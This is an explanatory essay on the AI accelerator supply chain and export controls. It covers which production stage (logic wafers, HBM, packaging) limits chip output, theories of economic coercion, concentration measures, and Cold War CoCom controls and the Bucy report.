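# Aiming AI hardware controls at the supply stage that binds

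## How an AI chip is made and what it means for a stage to bind

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the huge amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of the machines, factories and expertise for making these chips are in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (the "allied countries"). Since October 2022 the United States, joined by some of the others, has used export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad, to restrict China's supply of AI chips and of the means to make them. A chip goes through several stages of production before it reaches a data centre, and a government can put a control on any of them. A control's effect depends partly on which stage is in short supply, and that changes from year to year.

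### From fab tools to a server

The American firm Nvidia designs most AI chips, and each one it sells is a package of many pieces of silicon. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's Blackwell contains two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy.

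Chipmaking begins with fab tools, the machines inside a chip factory, or fab. Deposition machines lay material on a thin disk of silicon called a wafer, lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, etching machines cut the pattern in, and inspection machines check for faults. An advanced chip needs hundreds of these steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Tools make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs. The most expensive tool, at nearly $400 million, is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. China has never received one, though it has bought many of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines.

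A logic fab takes each wafer through these steps over a few months, then saws it into dies. TSMC in Taiwan dominates this work, and SMIC is China's leading logic fab company. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing, but usable output also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get bigger, roughly as e^(−defects per cm² × area). At an assumed 0.1 defects per cm², 67% of 4 cm² dies have no defects, compared with 45% of 8 cm² dies. Regardless of yield, a single die cannot be much larger than 8.5 cm², so designers who want more arithmetic capacity in one package put several dies side by side.

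HBM starts out as ordinary computer memory, DRAM, made in a different kind of fab. Memory makers etch vertical holes through each DRAM die, fill them with metal, thin the dies, and stack eight or twelve of them on a base die. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains why this is hard to do at scale. The vertical connections take up area, so each wafer holds less memory. Stacking also compounds small failure rates. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-high stacks work (0.99⁸), and about 89% of twelve-high stacks do. The bonding machines are another bottleneck. One South Korean firm, Hanmi, had a near monopoly on them. When it pulled its service engineers out of SK Hynix's fabs in 2025 over an order placed with a rival, Patel and colleagues thought SK Hynix might be months or even weeks from being unable to ship.

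Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM. Each stack of recent HBM connects to the processor through more than a thousand wires, far too many for a circuit board. The packager therefore sets the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate. TSMC calls its process for this chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.

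The last stage is server assembly. Contract manufacturers, the largest of which are Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, mount the packages on circuit boards. They then build the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network links. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 chips. Cloud companies then install the racks in data centres.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, collects market shares for most of these stages, mainly for 2025.

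| Stage | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fab tools, all kinds | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% for the top five |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | TSMC | 92% in Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | about 57% for SK Hynix, nearly all for the three together |
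| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia | 86% |

The figure for Taiwan's logic share is less reliable than the others because it comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since committed $265 billion to Arizona. The HBM split changes from quarter to quarter.

### The smallest input sets the output

A chip needs all of its parts, in fixed proportions, and a surplus of one cannot stand in for a lack of another. The number of finished chips in a month is therefore

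$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{logic dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}},\ \text{packaging slots}\right) \times \text{packaging yield}$$

where the dies and stacks are working ones, and a packaging slot is the capacity to assemble one package. The binding stage is whichever of the three terms is smallest. More of any other input adds nothing.

A chip like Blackwell has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that fabs deliver 2.4 million good logic dies a month, enough for 1.2 million chips. Memory makers deliver 8 million stacks a month, enough for 1 million chips. Packaging lines can package 700,000 chips a month, and 90% of those work, which leaves 630,000.

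| Invented example | Logic allows | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Finished chips | Binding stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 630,000 | Packaging |
| Packaging grows to 1.3 million slots | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 900,000 | HBM |
| HBM then grows to 12 million stacks | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,080,000 | Logic dies |

Packaging capacity rises by 86% in the second row, but output rises by only 43%, because HBM becomes the limit partway. Adding 50% more HBM then raises output by only 20% before the logic dies run out.

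A government that wants to reduce output can use the same arithmetic. At the start of the example, taking away a quarter of the HBM doesn't change output, because the remaining 6 million stacks are enough for 750,000 chips and packaging can handle only 700,000. Taking away half makes HBM the binding stage and cuts output to 450,000. Taking away all the HBM stops production, as would taking away all the logic dies or all the packaging.

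The formula is a simplification. It omits fab tools because they determine how fast the other terms can grow and have little effect on how many chips are made this month. Stockpiles let a chipmaker make more chips for a while than its current supply allows. The proportions are also a design choice, so a designer short of HBM can use a slower kind of memory and accept lower performance. And the formula counts chips, whereas AI developers care about total computing capacity, which also depends on how good each chip is.

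A binding stage is also different from a chokepoint, which is a stage where a few firms or countries control almost all of the supply and are hard to replace. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is about as clear an example of a chokepoint as there is. Yet in July 2026 TSMC, which buys many of these machines, told investors that it did not expect its tool suppliers to limit its expansion plans.

### What is scarce in late 2026

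The limit on world supply has already moved at least once. Packaging was the major bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. By January 2026, TSMC's managers were saying that their own wafer supply, rather than electricity, was mainly what held AI back, according to the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog's account of the company's earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Early that year, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also traced the shortage to fabrication, of memory as well as logic chips, and ranked wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process among the biggest constraints.

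After that the accounts differ. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, an industry newsletter, argues that the constraint moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026. It cites an estimate by TrendForce, a market research firm, that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS would narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. TSMC's own statements don't fit this account well. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging process because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but had nowhere to package them. The same month Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported shortages of both advanced wafers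 and CoWoS. By October Wei was emphasizing wafers. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported him as saying that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders.

The case that HBM is the stage that binds rests largely on price. TrendForce expects the price per gigabit to rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). HBM also takes three to four times the wafers of ordinary DRAM, which helps explain why *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) finds that AI demand for HBM is causing shortages in other industries. HBM is clearly scarce, but price is a poor way to compare it with logic, because memory makers respond to a shortage by raising prices, while TSMC makes customers wait for an allocation.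 Wei told analysts that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, since its customers could not survive it, and he joked about envying memory makers their 86% gross margins.

Leading-edge logic wafers look like the binding stage for world supply in late 2026, but only narrowly. If wafer supply alone grew, packaging or HBM would probably become the limit fairly soon, and different chip designers may well be facing different limits at once. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), from 4 December, adds that Broadcom, another AI chip designer, is also short of optical components and circuit boards. Electricity is a slower constraint. Akimitsu notes that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. However, TSMC, which sends staff to check on data centres in the United States, told investors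 in October that its cloud customers were well prepared.

TSMC's additional 3-nanometre fabs will not start volume production until between the first half of 2027 and 2028, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a partial transcript of the October call. In that call TSMC also described the supply of fab tools as tight, having been confident about it in July. Nvidia is paying suppliers to expand. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, counts billion-dollar deals with six firms in substrates, packaging, testing and optics, with the added supply arriving in 2027 and 2028. NVIDIA (2026) has announced further substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. This spending suggests that Nvidia does not expect wafers to remain the only limit.

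Chinese chip designers mostly cannot buy from the firms in the table, so they depend on SMIC for logic dies and on a young domestic memory industry, led by CXMT, for HBM, supplemented by stockpiles and smuggled parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, and identifies HBM as the binding constraint that year. Huawei's designs support this reading. One version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, seems to use a slower memory that CXMT could already make in volume. Huawei seems to be saving its scarce HBM for another version, the 950DT, whose work depends more on memory speed. Epoch AI expects that by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows, the constraint will start to shift towards the weaker performance of each chip.

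So the supply of TSMC's wafers can limit AI chip production worldwide while the supply of HBM limits it in China. If Nvidia is short of wafers, an extra million HBM stacks on the open market might add few chips anywhere. If Huawei got the same million stacks, they would lead almost directly to more chips, provided they suited its designs.

### The legal instruments

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences and writes most of the rules. It has several ways of deciding which shipments need a licence, and it often combines them.

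A product threshold controls goods based on what they can do. For example, a chip above a set level of processing performance needs a licence, but one just below it may not, so the exact threshold matters a great deal to designers. Countrywide controls extend the licence requirement to every buyer in a given country, so an exporter cannot avoid it by finding a less suspicious customer there.

The Entity List names particular organisations, including Huawei, and suppliers need a licence to send them even equipment that unlisted firms in the same country can buy freely. Its weakness is that a listed company can buy through others. IAPS describes Huawei using sprawling networks of affiliated firms to get access to DUV immersion machines.

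Under end-use controls, a machine that is otherwise free to ship needs a licence if the buyer is likely to use it to make advanced AI chips or fab tools. This is hard to check inside China because BIS needs the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect.

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS require a licence for goods made outside the United States if American technology, software or tools were used to make them. Since nearly every advanced fab uses some American equipment, the rule can in principle cover most of the supply chain. Japan and the Netherlands also have their own controls on fab tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that coordinates export controls, covers these tools too, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, which limits what it can add.

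## When control of one stage gives leverage

These instruments let a government stop a shipment, but they don't determine how much the buyer then loses. Economists studied that question long before AI chips existed. The founding text is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a response to Germany's use of trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. Hirschman's argument depends on an asymmetry: if a small country does most of its trade with one large partner, a break in that trade hurts the small country badly and the large one hardly at all. The large country can therefore demand concessions in return for continuing to trade. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, quote his advice that small countries avoid having "too large a share of their trade with any single great trading country".

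The AI chip supply chain runs through very few channels, most of them in allied countries. Adam Smith expected free trade to have so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one.

### Hubs and the states that govern them

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, moved the argument from pairs of trading countries to networks. Firms looking for efficiency end up routing most of their business through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can then cut off an adversary or collect information on what passes through, which they call the chokepoint and panopticon effects. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

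A state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and it needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its European allies had both with SWIFT, so as long as they agreed, they could monitor payments and shut countries out. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could collect information from the internet's hubs but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

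The hubs for AI chips are spread across several allied countries, and Farrell and Newman expect states in this position to need each other's cooperation. The foreign direct product rule reduces that need because it reaches factories abroad. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model the choice between pressing foreign firms and pressing their governments, and treat the best policy as a mix of the two. The panopticon effect also has a counterpart here, because a firm that makes most of the world's AI chips has records of who ordered them.

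The theory fits chips only partly. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT on its own, because the banks it pays would have to leave too, whereas a lithography machine works just as well if nobody else owns one. China's need for foreign machines and HBM is closer to what Farrell and Newman call bilateral dependence, where a country relies on another's goods and has no substitute supplier. They distinguish this from the network power their theory describes. The difference affects how long leverage lasts. A country has to persuade many others to move with it if it wants to leave a payment network, but it can work alone on the engineering needed to replace a machine supplier, though that may be very hard.

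### Measuring the loss

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give a way to measure such dependence. They define a country's power over a target as the gap between how well off the target is with access to that country's goods and how well off it is without them. If a target can replace one input with another to some degree, a complete cut-off costs it

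$$\text{loss} = \frac{\beta}{\sigma - 1}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\Omega}$$

where Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the goods in question, σ is how easily it can substitute other inputs for them, and β reflects returns to scale. The loss is in logarithms of output. Suppose the goods make up 20% of spending and β is 0.8. If substitution is easy (σ = 6), output falls by about 3.5%. If it is hard (σ = 1.5), output falls by about 30%.

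At σ = 1 or below, the inputs are complements, and losing any one of them stops production, whatever its share of the cost. The minimum formula for chips is an extreme case of this. Akimitsu makes the same point about gallium. The metal is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price would barely change that cost, but a chip that needs gallium can't be made without it.

So the substitution that matters for AI chips is between suppliers of the same input, such as Chinese HBM for Korean HBM. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about ASML's machines, arguing that a threat to withhold them from China is powerful only as long as China can't buy or build a close substitute.

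Their later model adds the target's response. Governments first set taxes and subsidies for their own firms. A dominant country then demands concessions in return for continued access to its inputs, before production begins. Because governments anticipate these demands, they subsidise domestic alternatives and discourage use of the dominant country's goods. In the simplest version, the dominant country can later extract everything its inputs are worth, and each target does best to cut itself off completely in advance. Clayton and colleagues call that result stark, and in the general version targets only move towards cutting themselves off. The dominant country can even gain by committing to demand less, because other countries then have less reason to reduce their reliance on it.

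Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises very steeply as control of an input nears 100%. If a dominant country withholds a fraction ω of the foreign supply, the effective price of foreign supply is multiplied by (1/(1−ω))^(1/(σ−1)). With the σ of 1.78 that they use for financial services, withholding 80% multiplies the price by about 8, and withholding 90% multiplies it by about 19. With the σ of 6 that they use for other goods, the factors are only 1.4 and 1.6. Neither value describes AI chips, but the pattern suggests that where substitution is hard, even a small rival supplier removes a lot of leverage. They think a supplier with 10% of the market would protect a small or medium-sized economy from much of the pressure; China would need a supplier with a larger share.

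This theory needs two adjustments for chip controls. First, most of it concerns threats, and Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, likewise defines the subject as gaining a bargaining advantage. A threat works best if nobody has to carry it out, whereas controls on AI chips are largely meant to deny the target chips. The target therefore can't regain its supply by making a concession, which gives it more reason to replace that supply. Second, the model covers only the medium run, in which a target can't build a new industry after the cut-off. Clayton and colleagues leave construction time to future work, but it is a large part of the question for chips.

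### Scarcity and concentration

Allied control of a stage's supply can give leverage over China whether or not the stage is scarce. The allied monopoly on EUV machines, for example, gives leverage even when there are enough machines for every permitted buyer. Allied control and worldwide scarcity often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but scarcity alone doesn't give leverage. Grid connections are scarce in the United States, yet that shortage gives Washington nothing to withhold from China.

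Denial depends on who holds the supply. Let C be the number of chips a target makes each month while it can still import an input. Let d be the number for which it could get that input after a denial, from its own factories, stockpiles, substitutes and smuggling. The minimum formula then gives

$$\text{monthly loss} = \max(0,\ C - d)$$

This expression doesn't include how plentiful the input was beforehand. Suppose a country makes enough logic dies domestically for 300,000 chips a month and can import enough HBM for 1 million chips and enough packaging for 400,000. Its logic production is the binding stage.

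| Allies deny | What the target can still supply | Chips per month | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 300,000 | |
| HBM | HBM for 60,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Packaging | Packaging for 350,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Both | HBM for 60,000, packaging for 350,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

HBM was the most abundant input before the denial, but denying it makes it the binding stage and does by far the most damage. Denying packaging doesn't reduce the number of chips the target can make, although domestic packaging may be more expensive or less reliable, which the formula leaves out. The allies can't directly withhold logic dies, the binding stage at the start, because the target makes its own. They could withhold the fab tools, but that works more slowly.

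A control with no effect today can still be useful as insurance. Suppose the allies have already denied the target HBM, leaving it with enough for 60,000 chips, and tool controls then reduce its logic production from 300,000 chips' worth to 150,000. Output stays at 60,000 as long as HBM is the limit. Once the target makes enough HBM of its own for more than 150,000 chips, however, the tool controls cap output at 150,000.

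### What scarcity does change

The exporter's costs do depend on scarcity. As Clayton and colleagues point out, a country that refuses to sell to a target has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price. In a shortage, other buyers are already waiting, so if TSMC turned down a Chinese order in late 2026, it could give the wafers to another customer. In a glut, the same refusal might leave a production line idle. A threat that works costs the exporter nothing, but a denial costs it sales for as long as the control lasts, and a decade-long control will probably go through some bad years for the industry.

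A shortage affects how willingly suppliers comply with a control. A firm with a full order book has less reason to lobby against the control, design a product that falls just under the threshold, or overlook a suspicious distributor. But a shortage also raises what denied buyers will offer, so some suppliers and middlemen will be more tempted to break the rules.

In a shortage, a smuggler also has to outbid legitimate customers, so a given budget buys fewer diverted chips. The buyer may be more desperate too, which can raise the smuggler's margin. On balance, a shortage probably reduces the number of chips that leak, but this depends on how much the target will spend. A licensed sale also hurts other buyers more in a shortage, because the chips come out of someone else's order.

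Scarcity also makes access to chips more valuable as a reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept government oversight, and letting countries import them only if they have a certified regulatory regime. Such access is worth little to a country that can make good enough chips itself.

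### What a concentration score can show

If jurisdiction over supply matters more than scarcity, it would help to have a measure of it. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which descends from Hirschman's 1945 book and which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

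The authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. For HBM, shares of 57%, 22% and 21% give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the score Akimitsu reports. For packaging, he squares TSMC's 90% and ignores the small firms that hold the rest, so his 8,100 is a lower bound.

| Stage | Score by firm | Equivalent number of equal firms | Score if the allied countries acted as one seller |
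|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 8,100 | 1.2 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

The last column, which is not in Akimitsu's paper, is closer to what matters for export controls. HBM looks the least concentrated of the three because three firms compete to sell it. But those firms are all South Korean or American, so if both governments forbid a sale, the competition doesn't help the buyer.

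Akimitsu argues that a high score for one of these stages "reflects a genuine bottleneck", because he draws each market around a single step for which buyers have few or no substitutes. That is reasonable for a buyer who has to take world supply as it is, but not for a country that can build the stage itself. Suppose one firm does 90% of the world's packaging and the target country's own firms do 2%. If the target's chip designers need 1.5% of world capacity, they lose nothing when the big firm turns them away. If they need 10%, they lose four-fifths of their output. The score is about 8,100 in both cases because it doesn't measure how much the target needs. Packaging also scores higher than HBM, but the order is probably reversed for China, which can package chips at home more readily than it can make HBM.

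By Akimitsu's own account, China's near-monopoly on gallium rests on low prices, which are a weaker barrier than technical difficulty. China produces 99% of the world's supply, which gives a score of 9,804, higher than packaging's. Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium they could extract from it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it because Chinese gallium was cheaper.

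An export ban removes that obstacle by taking the cheap incumbent out of the market. It does the same for Chinese firms trying to make whatever the allies withhold, giving them customers who previously preferred the foreign product. How much this speeds them up depends on whether price or know-how was holding them back. Akimitsu accepts that a high market share need not mean market power where entry is easy, and Clayton and colleagues say that power is not a simple function of a concentration index.

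The score is more useful for judging how hard a denial would be to organise, because it is much easier to get a few firms to stop selling than dozens. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

### Five tests for the cases

The monthly loss adds up for as long as C is larger than d. In the invented example, if the target's own HBM production rises steadily over four years from enough for 60,000 chips a month to enough for 300,000, the target loses about 5.8 million chips in total. If the rise takes two years, it loses half as many.

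This treats C as fixed, though the target would probably have expanded its other stages as well. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) adopts the political scientist David Baldwin's principle of judging an economic measure against what would have happened without it. For a chip control, that means estimating how many chips the target would have made with continued imports and how quickly it would have built its own supply anyway. The paper also objects that theories based on network position leave out the target's internal politics. That objection is fair here because how much a government will spend on replacing an import is partly a political decision.

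Each test below concerns part of the gap between C and d. A clear failure on any of the first four means that controlling the stage gives little leverage, regardless of the other results.

1. Does the stage bind the target once allies deny it? The comparison is between what the target can still get of the denied input and what its other stages could use. World scarcity doesn't settle this.

2. Do allied countries hold the supply? This means counting governments as well as firms, since a single government that keeps selling can undo the denial.

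3. Can the target substitute something else? It might use an older machine, a slower memory or a design that needs less of the input. A poor substitute still reduces the loss.

4. Can allies enforce the denial? Large machines that need regular visits from the maker's engineers are easier to keep track of than small parts that pass through several traders.

5. How long does replacement take? The target can start work as soon as it expects a denial, which may be years before the rule takes effect.

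## Cold War controls on computers and chipmaking

The longest trial of such controls took place during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers, chipmaking equipment and many other goods to the Soviet bloc and China. They agreed on the restrictions in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. In the middle of this period an American task force asked which stage of production a government should control, and its answer still shapes policy.

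### A committee with a veto

CoCom had no treaty behind it and no power to punish anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technology, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that CoCom's members had ever put their agreement in writing. It thought American money held the committee together at first. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The members stayed anyway, though German officials warned OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal body.

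The committee kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear goods and one for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers. It grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 in 1958 and stood at about 150 through most of the 1970s. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, since one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of them.

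A government that wanted to let one of its firms sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, which any member could veto. In 1977 the members dealt with 1,087 requests and refused only 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Approved exceptions were worth $214 million that year, up from $11 million in 1967, and computers were prominent among them. The United States also made about half the requests, because American firms led the world in computers. The low refusal rate probably understates the veto's effect, because firms had little reason to apply for sales they expected to be refused.

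Governments could get around the veto by invoking the national interest and selling anyway, which they did about a dozen times in thirty years. More often they kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them directly with other governments.

The United States also kept its own, longer list and sometimes refused sales alone, with poor results. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company eventually won the contract. To limit such losses, American law required foreign firms to get a US licence before reselling American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends that requirement to foreign-made goods.

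### Thresholds that had to keep rising

CoCom and the American authorities decided which computers to control largely by speed. In the mid-1980s, US Defense Department officials spoke of a "red line" for mainframes at a processing data rate of 48 million. According to the news report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Commerce Department officials replied that CoCom had explicitly rejected any red line, but agreed that a threshold existed in practice.

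By the early 1990s, regulators measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the American threshold was 12.5 MTOPS. Tech Monitor reported that the Commerce Department planned to raise it to 67. The department's Office of Foreign Availability, which studied what buyers could already get from other countries, announced the plan. US law required the government to make such a change unilaterally if CoCom did not agree to it within four months.

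That plan was soon out of date. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) describes an increase to 194 MTOPS that September and a proposal that CoCom accept 500 MTOPS, forty times the old figure. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the forerunner of BIS, raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

A fixed speed limit on computer exports covers more ordinary machines every year, because chips keep improving. Regulators can raise the limit, which lets the target country buy faster computers, or keep it and end up requiring licenses for office equipment. Performance thresholds for AI chips have the same problem. It is less severe for controls on a type of machine, such as EUV lithography machines, which stay hard to make for longer.

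### The Bucy report

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed a different approach in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. The report is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments who led the task force. Subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and the semiconductor group included Gordon Moore of Intel.

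Bucy and his colleagues thought the government was watching the wrong exports. The Commerce Department received more than 200 licence applications a day and seemed to give a routine product sale as much attention as a deal to build a factory. They argued that a country gains the most capability from learning how to design and manufacture things, "the detail of how to do things". It can build on that knowledge, and the exporter can never take it back.

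The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first. Licences with extensive teaching came second, followed by joint ventures, technical exchanges and training. Process equipment came sixth if the seller supplied know-how with it and eleventh if not. Finished products sold without operating and maintenance data came fourteenth, above only undocumented proposals, commercial literature and trade exhibits. The task force had found that taking a product apart rarely shows how to make it.

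They therefore wanted the government to concentrate on

- detailed design and manufacturing know-how
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing
- products that come with sophisticated instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them.

A keystone machine completes a production line and lets the buyer make full use of the rest of it. It matters most when it is the only unusual machine on the line and the rest are general-purpose. In the minimum formula, it is the one input the buyer lacks, so a single purchase can bring a lot of idle capacity into use. Whether a machine is a keystone depends on what the buyer already has, so a machine that is plentiful in the West could still be a keystone for a Soviet factory.

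Bucy's group also distinguished two kinds of American lead. Where both countries were improving the same technology step by step, the group expected the gap to narrow whatever the exporter did. Controls could then only preserve a useful delay, and there was little point in refusing to sell something the buyer was about to make for itself. Where the United States had jumped to a new kind of technology, the group wanted it to withhold every key element.

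The task force wanted the government to stop relying on assurances of civilian use for manufacturing equipment and know-how. An exporter often had to obtain a statement of civilian use, and sometimes had to inspect a computer after delivery. But the exporter would then be reporting on its own customer, and nobody could ensure that a machine capable of making military parts never made any.

It also recommended that any CoCom country that let critical technology reach a communist state receive no more of it, and that neutral countries receive only what the United States would be willing to sell directly to communist countries.

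In return, the government would free most finished products from control and drastically shorten CoCom's list. It would still control products with significant military uses of their own, which officials would judge by what the product could do, not by what the buyer said it was for. An advanced AI chip would probably stay controlled under that test. Its value to China comes mainly from running it, and only a little from what engineers could learn by opening it up. The Bucy report therefore suggests that chipmaking tools deserve more attention, but it doesn't support selling chips and withholding only the tools.

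### What Washington took from it

Congress put Bucy's three categories into the Export Administration Act of 1979 almost word for word and told the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. OTA found that officials were already looking for critical technologies and keystone equipment when they prepared American proposals for CoCom's lists. By 1987, many people in the United States thought controls should concentrate on manufacturing equipment and turnkey plants.

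The government added controls on know-how and equipment but never lifted controls on most products in exchange. It was still setting speed limits for finished computers when CoCom closed. By 1978 the administration was telling Congress that CoCom's list reviews seldom produced dramatic changes and mostly updated technical descriptions. End-use promises also remained in use, and BIS still depends on them.

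Washington also did not cut off whole countries for leaks. In the best-known case, which came to light in 1987, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines and the electronics to run them. The machines could shape large submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. The exporters had described less capable machines in their paperwork, and the Japanese and Norwegian authorities allowed the shipments. Congress responded by barring Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports.

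A veto in Paris did not help here because it applied only to sales that governments declared truthfully. The machines also fit Bucy's definition of keystone equipment well. A shipyard needs only a few of them, so enforcers have to catch nearly every one.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

American agencies usually measured the Soviet lag as the time between the first delivery of a Western product and that of its Soviet equivalent. OTA's *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, part of the same 1979 study, collects these dates for computers. Later estimates come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* and the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (both 1985). The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) gives a broader figure, from a panel that reviewed the whole control system and had access to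 classified intelligence.

| Technology | Date | Soviet lag in years | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ural-1 computer, against IBM 650 | 1955 | 1 | OTA |
| Ural-4, against IBM 702 | 1962 | 7 | OTA |
| BESM-6, against IBM 7094 | 1966 | 4 | OTA |
| First Ryad mainframes, against IBM 360 | 1972–73 | 6–8 | OTA |
| Microelectronics as a whole | mid-1970s | 10–12 | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
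| Microelectronics as a whole | 1985 | 4–6 | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Microprocessors | 1985 | 4–6 | CIA |
| Memory chips | 1985 | 3–5 | CIA |
| Mainframes | 1985 | 7–8 | CIA |
| Magnetic disks | 1985 | about 10 | CIA |
| Most technology with civilian and military uses | 1987 | 5–10 | National Academies |

A lag stated in years can obscure a large gap in capability. If performance doubles every two years, a country six years behind has machines an eighth as fast, and one ten years behind has machines a thirty-second as fast. Measuring the lag by first deliveries also understates it for a country that makes very few units. The CIA thought that counting quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the mainframe lag. It suspected that Soviet microprocessor output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of the 60 million or more that companies in the non-communist world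 shipped in 1983. Low volume also slows learning, because a factory finds the causes of its defects by making many chips.

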